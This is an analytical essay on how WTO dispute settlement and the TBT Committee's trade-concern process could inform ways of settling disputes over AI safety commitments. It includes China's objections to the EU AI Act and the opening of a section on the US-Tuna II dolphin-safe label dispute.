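# Settling disputes over AI safety standards: lessons from trade law

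## How WTO disputes work, and what AI safety commitments exist

An AI safety commitment is a state's or firm's promise or legal duty to test AI models, limit their risks or report on them. Most such commitments rely on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers and regulators use them to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. If one government says that another government or a company has not met its commitment, who decides whether that is true, and what happens if it is?

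For many of today's AI safety commitments, nobody decides whether they have been broken, and a breach has no set consequence. Trade law deals with both matters more fully. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has administered the main agreements on world trade since 1995. It had 166 members when its secretariat published *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a report on AI and trade. Any member can take a dispute with another to a formal ruling without the other's consent. Several of the best-known cases have been about whether a safety measure, such as a ban on a food or a condition on a label, protects people and animals or mainly protects local producers.

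### The WTO procedure, step by step

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) contains the rules and binds every member. The Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all the members, runs the procedure. Only governments (and a few customs territories that are members in their own right) can bring a case or respond to one, so a company that wants to bring a case has to persuade its government to do so. The complaining government does not have to show that it has been harmed. A WTO brochure cites the long dispute over European banana imports, in which the United States was a complainant even though it exports hardly any bananas.

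A case begins when the complaining government sends a written request for consultations, which identifies the measure it is challenging and the legal basis of the complaint. The other side has 10 days to reply and 30 days to start the talks, which are confidential. If the two have not settled within 60 days of the request, the complainant may ask for a panel. In urgent cases, such as those over perishable goods, it may ask after 20 days.

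A panel, usually of three people, makes the first ruling in a dispute. The accused government can delay the panel's establishment by one meeting of the Dispute Settlement Body but cannot prevent it. Citizens of the disputing countries may not serve unless both sides agree, and if the parties cannot settle on panelists within 20 days, either can have the WTO's Director-General choose them. Most panelists are officials, lawyers or academics who work on trade. They may consult outside experts on a scientific or technical point, or ask a group of experts for a written report. The panel generally has six months to give the parties its findings, and its report should reach all members within nine months of the panel's establishment.

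Before 1995, a ruling took effect only if every country agreed to adopt it, so the losing country could block it. Under the 1994 rules, members adopt a panel's report within 60 days of its circulation unless one of the parties appeals or all members agree to reject it. A country that wants to block a ruling must therefore persuade every other member, "including its adversary in the case", as the WTO writes in its guide.

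Either party may appeal on questions of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven members, three of whom hear each case. It is supposed to rule within 60 days and never take more than 90. But it has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, and *WTO Dispute Settlement* (2026), a set of slides from the Washington International Trade Association, marks this step "not functioning". A losing government can now stop a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it.

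An adopted ruling requires the losing government to bring its measure into line with the agreement. The panel may suggest how, but the government chooses. If it cannot comply at once, it gets a "reasonable period of time". The parties can agree on the length. If they don't, an arbitrator sets it, under a guideline of at most 15 months from adoption, though particular circumstances can justify a shorter or longer period. Governments often change a measure just enough to claim that they have complied. If the two sides disagree about that, a compliance panel, made up of the original panelists where possible, has 90 days to report.

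In trade law, adjudicators also decide whether the loser has done what the first ruling required, which is unusual in international law. *Remedies and Compliance* (Vidigal, 2022) points out that most international courts give judgment and leave compliance to politics. If a state ignores the International Court of Justice, for instance, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, which may decline to act.

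If the loser has not complied by the deadline, the winner can ask it to negotiate compensation, which is voluntary. If they do not agree within 20 days of the deadline, the winner may seek permission to retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits from the loser, usually by raising tariffs on its goods. The members grant permission unless all of them object. Retaliation should start in the same sector as the breach and may extend to other sectors or agreements only if retaliating in the same sector would be impracticable or ineffective. Its value must equal the harm the breach is causing, and arbitrators settle disagreements over the amount. Retaliation must end once the loser complies or the two sides settle. Vidigal finds that complainants seldom retaliate even when they have permission. They seek it because the threat of retaliation gives the other side a reason to comply or settle.

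Under general international law, a wrongdoer owes reparation for the damage it has done, but a WTO member that loses a case only has to stop the violation. It owes nothing for the exports that others lost while the case ran, so it benefits from delay. The time limits allow two months for consultations, about twelve from the creation of the panel to the adoption of an appeal ruling, fifteen for compliance and three for a compliance panel, or about 32 months in total. The WTO describes its timetable as a set of target figures, and the Cato Institute (2019), which compared the deadlines with practice, found that real cases overrun them and that a member can break the rules for three years or more before it faces any penalty. An exporter may survive a three-year wait, but a commitment to test an AI model before release would achieve little on that schedule, because leading developers replace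 their best models within months.

Under Article 23 of the WTO rules, no member may declare that another has broken an agreement, or retaliate for it, except through the WTO's dispute procedure. Vidigal sees this as the deeper purpose of the system, which gives two governments an objective basis for renegotiating and keeps a dispute from escalating through repeated retaliation. This is probably the feature governments would most want to copy for AI, where the most likely accusers are rival powers with good reason to disbelieve each other.

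### The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade

Disputes over product rules often arise under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which is annexed to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*. It covers goods, and it applies to technical regulations (mandatory government rules on a product's characteristics or related production methods), voluntary standards, and conformity assessment (testing, inspection or certification to show whether a product meets a rule or standard). Governments may choose their own aims, but the agreement limits how they pursue them. Its open list of legitimate objectives includes national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of health, safety and the environment. A technical regulation may not treat imports worse than similar domestic products, or one country's products worse than another's.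 It also may not restrict trade more than is necessary to meet its objective, "taking account of the risks non-fulfilment would create". The agreement strongly encourages governments to build on international standards, according to the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade*, so it matters who writes those standards.

Few complaints under the agreement reach a panel. Governments notify draft rules to the TBT Committee, which includes all WTO members, and any member can raise a trade concern, a formal question or objection about another member's measure. In the foreword to the WTO's report on AI, Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala argues that the organisation's role as a forum for discussion suits AI particularly well, because the technology is complex, changes fast and crosses borders by nature.

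### Four kinds of AI safety commitment

AI has no equivalent of the WTO's dispute system. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for one and notes that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broadly worded principles. As of December 2026, AI safety commitments are a mixture of binding laws, company pledges, political declarations and understandings between pairs of governments. How far a complaint could get depends almost entirely on which type of commitment it concerns.

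Binding law offers the most ways to enforce AI safety commitments. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. A company that builds its own product on someone else's model can file a complaint with the office under Article 89, and a panel of independent scientists can send it an alert. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and under Article 101 it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled the power to impose these fines to begin in August 2026. The developer can challenge the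 Commission's decision at the EU's Court of Justice. This whole process takes place within the EU's legal system, which has no special procedure for a foreign government that thinks the Commission is being too lenient with a European firm.

In the United States, much of the binding law comes from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York had already opened registration. In both states, the attorney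 general brings the lawsuits. A rival company or a foreign government can send the attorney general evidence but cannot force a suit.

A treaty on AI safety would have to deal with this split, as trade law does. Under Article 22.9 of the WTO rules, members can bring complaints over measures taken by regional and local authorities. The national government answers for those measures and must take whatever reasonable steps it can to secure compliance. If those steps fail, the other side may still retaliate. Without a similar rule, the US federal government could sign an agreement on evaluations and then say that the matter was up to California.

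Company pledges are weaker. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. That last promise is on its face stricter than much of the law, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. The signatories created no body to hear complaints and agreed on no penalty. A critic can complain only to the press or the company, and a regulator can step in only where another law applies, such as one on misleading statements. Still, the states and companies that met in Paris in November 2026 cited the pledges as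 groundwork for further cooperation.

That meeting produced the most recent of the political declarations, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. In the text published on the Dutch government's website, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and with a further qualification about existing practices. Nobody is assigned to decide when it is appropriate. A signatory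 that thinks another has fallen short has nowhere to file a complaint and no remedy to ask for. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked teeth, and noted that it sets no shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

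It is not entirely clear who promised what, because the published versions of the declaration differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, and says the statement remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch version also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine states, but it leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI, making nine companies. The host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch one refer to an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian text omits "verification". Such differences hardly matter in a political declaration, but lawyers would start with them in a dispute.

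The understandings between the United States and China are even weaker. In September 2026, after a summit, the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), found no mention of that agreement in any written statement from the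 talks. If either government thought the other had broken a commitment, it could raise the matter through the dialogue. That would be something like the first 60 days of a WTO case, except that neither government could take the dispute to a panel if the talks failed.

### Too much regulation and too little

A better system for settling disputes would not close the gap by itself, because the WTO's product safety rules guard against excessive regulation, while AI safety commitments guard against too little precaution. A government breaks the TBT Agreement when its safety rule discriminates or burdens trade more than its purpose requires, but it would not break the agreement by letting every product onto its market untested. A developer breaks an AI safety commitment when it skips an evaluation or releases a model without reducing its risks, and a state breaks one when it ignores its companies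 doing so. Trade panels have long experience judging whether a rule could have been less restrictive, but someone judging an AI commitment would mostly have to decide whether the precautions should have been stricter.

A skipped safety test is harder to detect than excessive regulation. Excessive regulation usually appears in a published law, and the exporters who lose money because of it will press their government to act. A skipped test leaves no public record, and the people it would have protected may never hear of it. The accuser would need the company's internal records to prove the breach. WTO panels may request information from anyone, and members "should" respond promptly and fully, but that power is weak against a developer guarding its most valuable secrets, or a state guarding its own.

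Records might not settle the matter either. Scholefield and colleagues note that evaluations cannot yet certify that a model is safe, and that small changes in the wording of a test can shift the results considerably. They also report Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. An accuser who had to prove that a rival's model was dangerous would often lose. In treaty proposals covered by the same review, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to show that their models are safe. Trade law has a more modest rule that might be easier to agree on. At the WTO, a proven breach is presumed to have done harm unless the other side proves otherwise. An AI agreement could likewise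 treat a missed evaluation as a breach in itself, whatever the model later turned out to be capable of.

Retaliation is harder to borrow. A government that wins at the WTO may suspend some of its own obligations towards the loser. Under the same rule for AI, a state could skip some of its own safety tests if a rival had skipped its tests, which would leave everyone worse off. The penalty would have to take another form, such as tariffs or limits on access to chips, and it is not obvious how large it should be. Lost exports can be estimated, but the harm from releasing an untested model is a risk that may come to nothing or may be far too large for any tariff to match. An order to comply in future also works much better for a tariff or a labelling rule, which a government can repeal, than for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are already public.

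The contrast between the two bodies of law is not absolute. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property requires members to give patents and copyrights a minimum of protection, so a government can lose a case for doing too little. According to the WTO brochure, 34 disputes have cited the agreement. The dispute rules also allow, at least on paper, a complaint about plain inaction, because Article 26.2 covers harm from "any situation" other than a breach or a specific measure. But members were less willing to be bound on inaction than on action, and for these complaints they kept the old procedure for adopting rulings, under which the losing government can block a ruling.

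The same AI rule can also be challenged as both too strict and too lax. A government that honours a safety commitment by requiring strict tests of every advanced model, including foreign ones, can face the objection that it is restricting trade more than necessary. If it relaxes the tests to avoid that objection, its partners can accuse it of breaking the commitment. Competition encourages governments to relax the tests, since, as Scholefield and colleagues warn, pressure between states could lead them to neglect safety. So far, only complaints about too much regulation have a forum, and China has already raised one against the EU's AI Act.

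## China's objections to the EU AI Act in the WTO's standards committee

China raised its objections in the TBT Committee in March 2022, more than two years before the Act became law. The committee meets about three times a year and cannot order a government to do anything. A discussion forum like this is probably the part of trade law that an AI agreement could copy most easily, since no government would have to accept a ruling. Experts disagree about how much the discussions achieve.

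### How a draft rule becomes a trade concern

A government drafting a technical regulation must tell other WTO members about it if the rule may significantly affect their trade and either there is no relevant international standard or the draft departs from it. The same duty applies to new procedures for testing or certifying products. While the draft can still change, the government must send the WTO Secretariat a notification naming the products covered and the aim of the rule. It must also give other members the text and, where possible, point out where it differs from international standards. Article 2.9 of the TBT Agreement requires the government to allow reasonable time for written comments and to take them into account, though it does not have to agree with them.

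Da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, considers notifications the cornerstone of the agreement because they give exporters time to prepare and let regulators hear about problems before the text is final. Members had sent more than 61,000 notifications by late 2025, according to *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann, 2025), a study of disagreements over digital trade. A growing number concern digital products. Locks (2023), a WTO official, listed drones, 5G equipment, medical software, self-driving vehicles and AI among the subjects. Da Fonseca Azevedo searched the notifications by keyword, sorted 3,676 results by hand and found about 500 measures on digital products up to July 2024. Members had raised 51 trade concerns about such products over the same period, roughly one for every ten notifications.

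Comments usually pass directly between the two governments, often in private. If the answers do not satisfy the government that asked, it can put the matter on the committee's agenda as a trade concern. It makes a statement, the other government replies, and the minutes record both. Other members can join in only to support the complaint. In June 2023, the United States, Mexico and the Dominican Republic raised concerns about Ireland's draft rules on alcohol, and nine more members supported them. At the same meeting, China objected to the EU's draft cybersecurity rules for digital products, and the WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023) lists no supporters. Nobody rules on who is right, and a government can raise the same concern at as many meetings as it likes.

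A formal dispute is the last step, and governments nearly always take the earlier steps first, though they don't have to. Lachmann counts 11 disputes that led to findings under the TBT Agreement, and in ten of them the complaint had already come up in the committee.

### What China asked for and how the EU replied

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU notified the draft to the committee on 11 November 2021 (G/TBT/N/EU/850). In the notification, the EU described the draft as limited to the "minimum necessary requirements" to protect safety and fundamental rights without unduly holding back the technology. It listed the draft's aims as consumer protection and the prevention of deceptive practices, human health or safety, quality requirements, and harmonisation. Most of these aims match or resemble the legitimate objectives listed in the agreement.

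A committee on goods was not an obvious place to discuss an AI law, because AI can reach a customer inside a car or as an online service. Sekine (2024), in *EU’s AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, notes that the EU itself has sided with countries that would apply the rules on services to digital products that can be delivered either way. But the Act treats AI systems much like other products, and Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, calls it "product safety legislation at heart". Governments have sometimes used the question of scope to avoid a discussion. South Korea argued in 2003 that its standard for wireless internet belonged under the services agreement, and China once said that questions about cross-border data transfers were outside the committee's remit. Lachmann finds that governments have lately stopped making such objections,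 and cites the exchange over the AI Act as an example. Soprana, in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024), sees potential for conflict under the TBT agreement, but a panel could not apply that agreement until it had decided whether the Act is a technical regulation. The committee could discuss the Act without deciding this first, which would be useful for AI because governments have yet to agree on what an AI system is.

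Canada raised the draft with the EU privately, in a committee created by their free trade agreement. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Meeting of the CETA Committee on Trade in Goods meeting* (2022), Canada pointed out on 8 March 2022 that many smaller firms have no staff to deal with regulation. The EU replied that the draft already included support for them. Canada also suggested letting each side's testing bodies certify AI products against the other side's rules, as they already could for some other goods. The EU was open to exploring this and agreed to a further meeting. Canada was asking for help in complying with the Act, which is much easier to grant than a change to the Act itself.

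China brought its concern (number 736 in the WTO's records) to the TBT Committee the same month and made eight points. It called the definition of an AI system too broad and asked the EU to narrow it. The EU answered that it had kept the definition as technology-neutral as possible, so that it would cover later inventions, and had built on the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

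China also asked the EU to drop a provision that gave market surveillance authorities, the regulators who check products on sale, access to an AI system's source code. The EU said regulators would get access only on a reasoned request, and only if they needed the code to check whether a high-risk system met the requirements. It believed this balanced intellectual property and public safety. Any government that wants to verify a safety commitment will face the same objection.

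From November 2022 through 2023, China questioned the conformity assessment procedures and asked whether the penalties were proportionate. It had already asked in its first statement for changes to the penalties. The EU replied that providers would follow the assessment that existing product laws required, and that the penalties were modelled on earlier legislation such as its data protection law.

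China raised fewer objections as these meetings went on, and it stopped asking for a new definition. Lachmann does not see this as progress, because the EU explained its draft each time and never treated China's points as suggestions that it might adopt. Da Fonseca Azevedo also found the exchanges superficial, writing that the two governments raised important questions but that "there are no deep discussions on the merits or proposal of technical solutions". The two judgments are not fully independent, since both scholars worked from the same minutes and Lachmann quotes da Fonseca Azevedo on this point.

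### Whether the objections changed the Act

The final Act, published in July 2024, is softer in places than the draft. The Commission had wanted the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be complete and free of errors. According to Sekine, critics thought this too heavy a burden, and the final text adds "to the best extent possible". In the ban on manipulative systems, "significant harm" replaced "physical or psychological harm". Regulators can still get access to source code, but Article 74(13) now allows this only after they have exhausted other tests and documents or found them insufficient. This moves towards China's position but falls well short of deleting the provision, as China wanted.

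The timing of these changes is consistent with Chinese influence, but there is no other good evidence that China caused them. The definition also changed, but Lachmann points to an analysis that found it as broad as before. Other critics had complained about the Act's scope and its demands on data, and the EU's own legislators decided what went into the text. Lukasz Gruszczynski's earlier study of REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, found that trade concerns contributed at most to changes on "secondary and technical issues", while the EU's internal process mattered most. Lachmann thinks the same is true of the AI Act. Evidence that China's statements made a difference would have to come from the drafting process, such as an official's note tying a change to a point China had raised, rather than from the committee's minutes.

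The duties on general-purpose models, which are the closest thing in the Act to an AI safety commitment, were not in the 2021 draft. EU legislators added them during the negotiations, so when China first objected, the Act contained nothing about evaluating the most capable models. AI rules are generally difficult to discuss at the drafting stage because both the rules and the technology can change a good deal before the law applies. The Act has kept changing since. In June 2026 the European Parliament held its first reading of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026) describes informal contacts beforehand between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission.

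Members have since objected to rules on related technologies. In 2025 the United States raised a concern about EU test procedures for event data recorders in heavy vehicles, and that November Japan raised one about changes to Viet Nam's cybersecurity law. In May 2026 China criticised a proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act at a WTO meeting. According to Yicai Global's *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*, which relied on an unnamed source, China said the EU could use "arbitrary" and non-technical criteria to label countries as security risks and then exclude their companies from 18 sectors related to information technology.

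### Concerns that come back at every meeting

China more often faces objections than raises them. Between 2017 and November 2025, other members raised their concern about its Cybersecurity Law 26 times and their concern about its Encryption Law 27 times, at practically every meeting. They raised a related concern, about older encryption rules and a scheme that grades information systems by how much protection they need, 37 times between 2011 and 2023. The United States and the EU first objected to China's plans in this area in March 2008.

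The complaints resemble those made about the AI Act. Japan, for example, has said that unclear parts of the Cybersecurity Law make it harder for its companies to sell in China. The discussion has largely stalled. At the June 2018 meeting, the governments on both sides of three of these concerns mostly referred to their statements from the previous meeting. Lachmann sees no sign that China is willing to adapt the two laws.

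China did withdraw one measure in this group, its rules on information technology in the insurance industry, and told the committee so in February 2020. Members raised a concern about India's telecommunications rules 30 times between 2010 and 2020. India repeatedly postponed the rules during that period, and Lachmann thinks the pressure may have helped. Critics of Viet Nam's cybersecurity rules have thanked it several times for constructive answers. These cases suggest that governments will sometimes delay a measure or give up a minor one, but they have been much less willing to rewrite a law that they regard as central to their security or standing.

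### Lachmann's study of 47 digital concerns

Lachmann tried to collect all the digital cases, which is valuable because a few cases like these could be picked to support either view of the committee. He started with the WTO's database of trade concerns, where three categories (cybersecurity, AI and the internet of things) contained 28 concerns. He then searched the other categories by keyword and applied two tests. First, the complaint had to be about what a rule required of the product itself, so complaints only about where testing took place or about a missing notification did not count. Second, the rule had to cover more than the product's physical parts. A concern about energy rules for wireless chargers failed the second test, while one about phones passed because the rules affected updates to their operating systems.

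Lachmann found 47 concerns about digital trade in the TBT Committee up to the summer of 2025, 25 of them from 2020 or later. Nineteen were raised against China and 16 against the EU, and China raised 14 of those 16. The United States raised or joined in raising 25, but only three were raised against it. The only concern that involved none of these three powers was a South Korean complaint about Russian vehicle rules. Lachmann found 12 more in other WTO bodies, about half of which overlapped with those in the TBT Committee. None of the concerns had turned into a formal dispute.

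In the committee's minutes, most digital concerns raised before 2015 were about transparency, such as requests for a translation or more time to comment. Since then, governments have more often objected to a rule's content and questioned whether it is compatible with the agreement. The exchanges have become more repetitive as the subject has become more political.

The sample is small, and Lachmann alone decided what counted as digital, although da Fonseca Azevedo reached a similar total (51) by a somewhat different method. I worry more about the minutes, because they record official statements that governments word carefully for an audience of rivals. A study of them will therefore tend to find fixed positions. If two governments settled part of their disagreement in a private meeting, the minutes might show only that one of them had stopped raising it.

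### How many concerns end in agreement

In the three decades to late 2025, members raised 886 trade concerns in the committee, only a small share of them digital. Over the same period, 57 disputes cited the TBT Agreement, and 11 of these led to findings under it, or about one for every 80 concerns. Defenders of the committee often cite this gap, but it does not show how many disputes the committee prevented, because many concerns are requests for clarification or more time that no government would have taken to a panel anyway.

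It would be better to know how the concerns ended, but the WTO records this only when members report it, and the records of three of its bodies differ widely. The food-safety committee deals with measures against pests, diseases and contaminants. The Council for Trade in Goods, or Goods Council, oversees the specialised committees and hears concerns about all trade in goods.

| WTO body | Concerns raised | Reported resolved | Reported partly resolved | Share resolved or partly resolved |
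|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT Committee (November 2025) | 886 | 12 | 13 | 3% |
| Food-safety committee (November 2026) | 640 | 326 | 75 | 63% |
| Goods Council (October 2026) | 241 | 46 | 39 | 35% |

None of the 25 concerns in the first row was digital. Differences in how actively each body checks whether concerns have been resolved probably explain much of why the food-safety committee appears about twenty times as successful as the TBT Committee. In 2026 the Secretariat wrote to 39 members about food-safety concerns that they had not raised since November 2024. *Members review progress in resolving SPS trade concerns at WTO* (WTO 2026) reports that 25 of them replied, describing 55 concerns as resolved and 19 as partly resolved. A year earlier, Lachmann had found 271 resolved concerns in that committee's records, and adding the 55 gives exactly the new total of 326. The total rose because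 the Secretariat asked, and some of the 55 concerns may have been resolved years before.

The Goods Council's figures also depend on the counting method. In November 2025 its Secretariat report listed 97 concerns as fully or partly resolved. A year later the number had fallen to 85, even though members had raised new concerns. In between, the council had decided to rely only on what the members that raised a concern reported about it, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). For the other 156 concerns, those members either said the problem remained or gave no information, and the published total does not separate the two.

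A concern can also remain unresolved after members stop raising it, although some researchers treat a concern as resolved if nobody has raised it for two years. China stopped raising a concern about India's telecommunications testing rules in 2021, then revived it in March 2025. The United States last objected to an EU proposal on radio equipment in November 2022, when it complained that the EU had not taken its comments on international standards into account. It evidently gave up on the discussion without getting what it wanted.

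A complaint can count as resolved because the importing country found a cheaper way to provide the same protection, or because it weakened a useful safety rule. Even an accurate report that the complaint was resolved would not show which of these happened. Judging an AI forum by the number of complaints it settles could therefore reward governments for dropping their evaluations.

### Early settlement or repeated statements

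The WTO Secretariat believes that trade concerns help to defuse tensions before they become disputes, including tensions over AI. In a 2020 book, Marianna Karttunen called the WTO's transparency rules "the real jewel in the crown", a phrase people more often use for the dispute system. Kateryna Holzer also described trade concerns as a way to avoid disputes in her 2019 study of the committee, but she identified some "eternal" concerns, which members raise at every meeting for at least five years without a solution or a dispute. The Secretariat's view makes sense, because officials who know the product can correct a misunderstanding with little effort while a rule is still a draft, and a regulator loses less face by changing a draft than by losing a case.

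Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala made the same case at the committee's 100th meeting in November 2026, when she praised its "quiet, regular, nuts-and-bolts work". Members discussed 79 trade concerns at that meeting and heard about progress on three earlier ones, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). The United Kingdom, Australia and Canada reported improvements on one of the three, which concerned Indonesia's law on halal products.

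Lachmann accepts that trade concerns in general may work this way but doubts that digital ones do. He draws on Holzer's own finding that concerns turned into disputes when a government had prepared a far-reaching measure and would not change it, when wider political tensions spilled over, when the two sides did not engage with each other's points, or when they engaged and still could not agree. The first three conditions often hold for digital concerns, and certainly for the AI Act, which the EU presents as a model of trustworthy AI for the world, yet no dispute has followed.

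Lachmann offers two explanations for the lack of a formal dispute. A losing government could appeal to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases, so a complainant might spend years on a case without getting an enforceable ruling. The complainant may also want to remain free to adopt a similar rule. If China won a case against the AI Act, for example, the precedent could be used against its own technology controls. If that is the reason, the absence of a dispute is weak evidence that the two sides have resolved anything.

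Repeating a complaint is still useful because it makes the other government justify itself in front of its trading partners and shows companies at home that their government is doing something. It also costs far less than litigation. Da Fonseca Azevedo criticizes the AI Act discussions but wants members to strengthen the system of notifications and concerns, because it brings regulators and technical experts together before a law is final.

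The evidence suggests that the committee probably helps governments settle narrow questions about testing procedures, deadlines and unclear terms. There is much less reason to think it can change a law on which a major power has staked its reputation, and the most important AI safety rules are likely to be laws of that kind.

### A facilitator for stalled concerns

The food-safety committee already has a possible remedy. Under a 2014 decision, a member can ask for consultations with another member, and a facilitator helps them look for a solution. The procedure has deadlines and ends with a report on the outcome. Da Fonseca Azevedo considers this an improvement on ordinary trade concerns, where public statements lead to no particular result and private talks often go unrecorded.

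A facilitator could have helped with China's complaint about source code. The central question was technical: what could a regulator learn from the code that it could not learn by testing the system or reading its documentation? An engineer whom both sides trusted might have helped them agree on when access was necessary and how to keep the code secret. It is harder to see how a facilitator could have helped with the breadth of the definition, because the EU wanted the Act to cover a wide range of systems and China did not. Lachmann is sceptical of mediation in such cases, since a government that will not change its position in the committee has little reason to change it in a smaller meeting.

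### Questioning lax rules as well as strict ones

An AI committee modelled on the TBT Committee would inherit the WTO's bias towards complaints about strict rules. The United States, for example, has had to answer only three concerns about its digital rules. Lachmann links the low number to the country's market-driven approach, which gives other members fewer comprehensive rules to object to. A government that required no evaluations would have no draft to notify, so other members could not raise a concern about it.

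An AI forum would therefore need a different starting point. Governments could report at fixed intervals on which models developers must evaluate, for which risks, and what happens when a model fails. They would also have to notify the forum of decisions to postpone, narrow or waive a requirement. The EU's partners could then ask whether its amendments to the AI Act reduced the protection in the original text. They could put the same question to a government that had promised to regulate and then done nothing.

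The questions would need a standard, and in place of the TBT Agreement's test of necessity, members could ask whether a government's requirements are strong enough to deliver the protection it has promised. That only works if the promise is fairly specific, such as a commitment to test before release whether a model can help with biological weapons, because critics could ask very little about a commitment to "responsible" development.

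It also matters who can raise a concern. There may be no group that complains about weak AI rules the way exporters complain about strict ones. A rival developer might prefer weak rules abroad, because they give it an argument for weaker rules at home. The countries with the most to fear from another country's lax rules may be those with no large AI developers, and smaller developing countries have hardly taken part in the WTO's digital concerns so far. A secretariat or a panel of independent scientists should therefore be able to raise a concern on its own initiative, much as the scientific panel under the AI Act can alert the AI Office.

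The forum should also let other governments defend a rule that has been challenged. In the TBT Committee, other members can support a complaint, but they do not join in to defend the rule. If a government were accused of making its evaluations too strict, others should be able to say that they rely on those evaluations and want them kept. Otherwise, the minutes would make it look as if no other government supported a useful precaution.

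Some details would have to stay confidential, since a full account of a dangerous capability or a weakness in a safeguard could help an attacker. China's first two statements on the AI Act were four months apart, which is a long time to wait for a second answer about a model that is already on sale. Written questions with a deadline of two or three weeks for replies would suit AI better, and the regular meetings could be reserved for disagreements that remain. When a concern closed, the secretariat could publish what had changed and whether the rule had become stricter or weaker, instead of asking the complainant years later whether it was satisfied.

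## The dolphin-safe tuna label: how judges review a standard based on risk

No government has yet asked a WTO panel to rule on an AI law, so disputes over other products are the best guide to how judges would treat one. The closest is probably *US–Tuna II (Mexico)*, a ten-year dispute over the words "dolphin-safe" on cans of tuna. Congress had set stricter conditions for using the label on tuna caught by the kind of fishing it thought most dangerous to dolphins, much as the EU's AI Act places stricter duties on the systems and models that EU legislators thought most dangerous to people. Mexico argued that these conditions fell on its own fleet while other fleets killed dolphins and kept the label.

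### The label and the complaint

In the eastern tropical Pacific, schools of tuna often swim beneath dolphins. Crews can catch the tuna by chasing the dolphins and closing a large net, called a purse seine, around both. This method, known as setting on dolphins, once killed so many dolphins that local populations shrank badly. Since 1999, an agreement among 14 countries, including Mexico and the United States, has capped the deaths at 5,000 a year. Observers recorded 1,168 in 2008.

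American law denied the label to any tuna caught by setting on dolphins, even under the agreement's controls. On large purse-seine vessels in the eastern tropical Pacific, the captain and an independent observer both had to certify that the crew had not set on dolphins during the voyage and that no dolphin had died or been seriously injured when the tuna was caught. Elsewhere, a purse-seine captain had to certify only that the crew had not set on dolphins, and most other vessels did not have to certify anything. Tuna from those waters could carry the official label even if dolphins had died in the nets.

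At least two thirds of Mexico's purse-seine fleet fished by setting on dolphins, a method the American fleet had given up in 1994. According to US government figures, 98.5% of the canned tuna imported in 2009 qualified for the label. Mexico requested consultations on 24 October 2008, according to USTR's *Measures Concerning the Importation, Marketing and Sale of Tuna and Tuna Products*.

Mexico challenged a statute, the regulations under it and the judgment of a US appeals court. The US Commerce Secretary had earlier found that setting nets on dolphins was not significantly harming the depleted populations, a finding that would have opened the label to much of Mexico's catch. American courts overturned the finding because officials had skipped studies that the statute required and the best evidence did not support their conclusion. The US government therefore had little freedom to settle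 the case by relaxing the rule.

### When a voluntary label counts as a technical regulation

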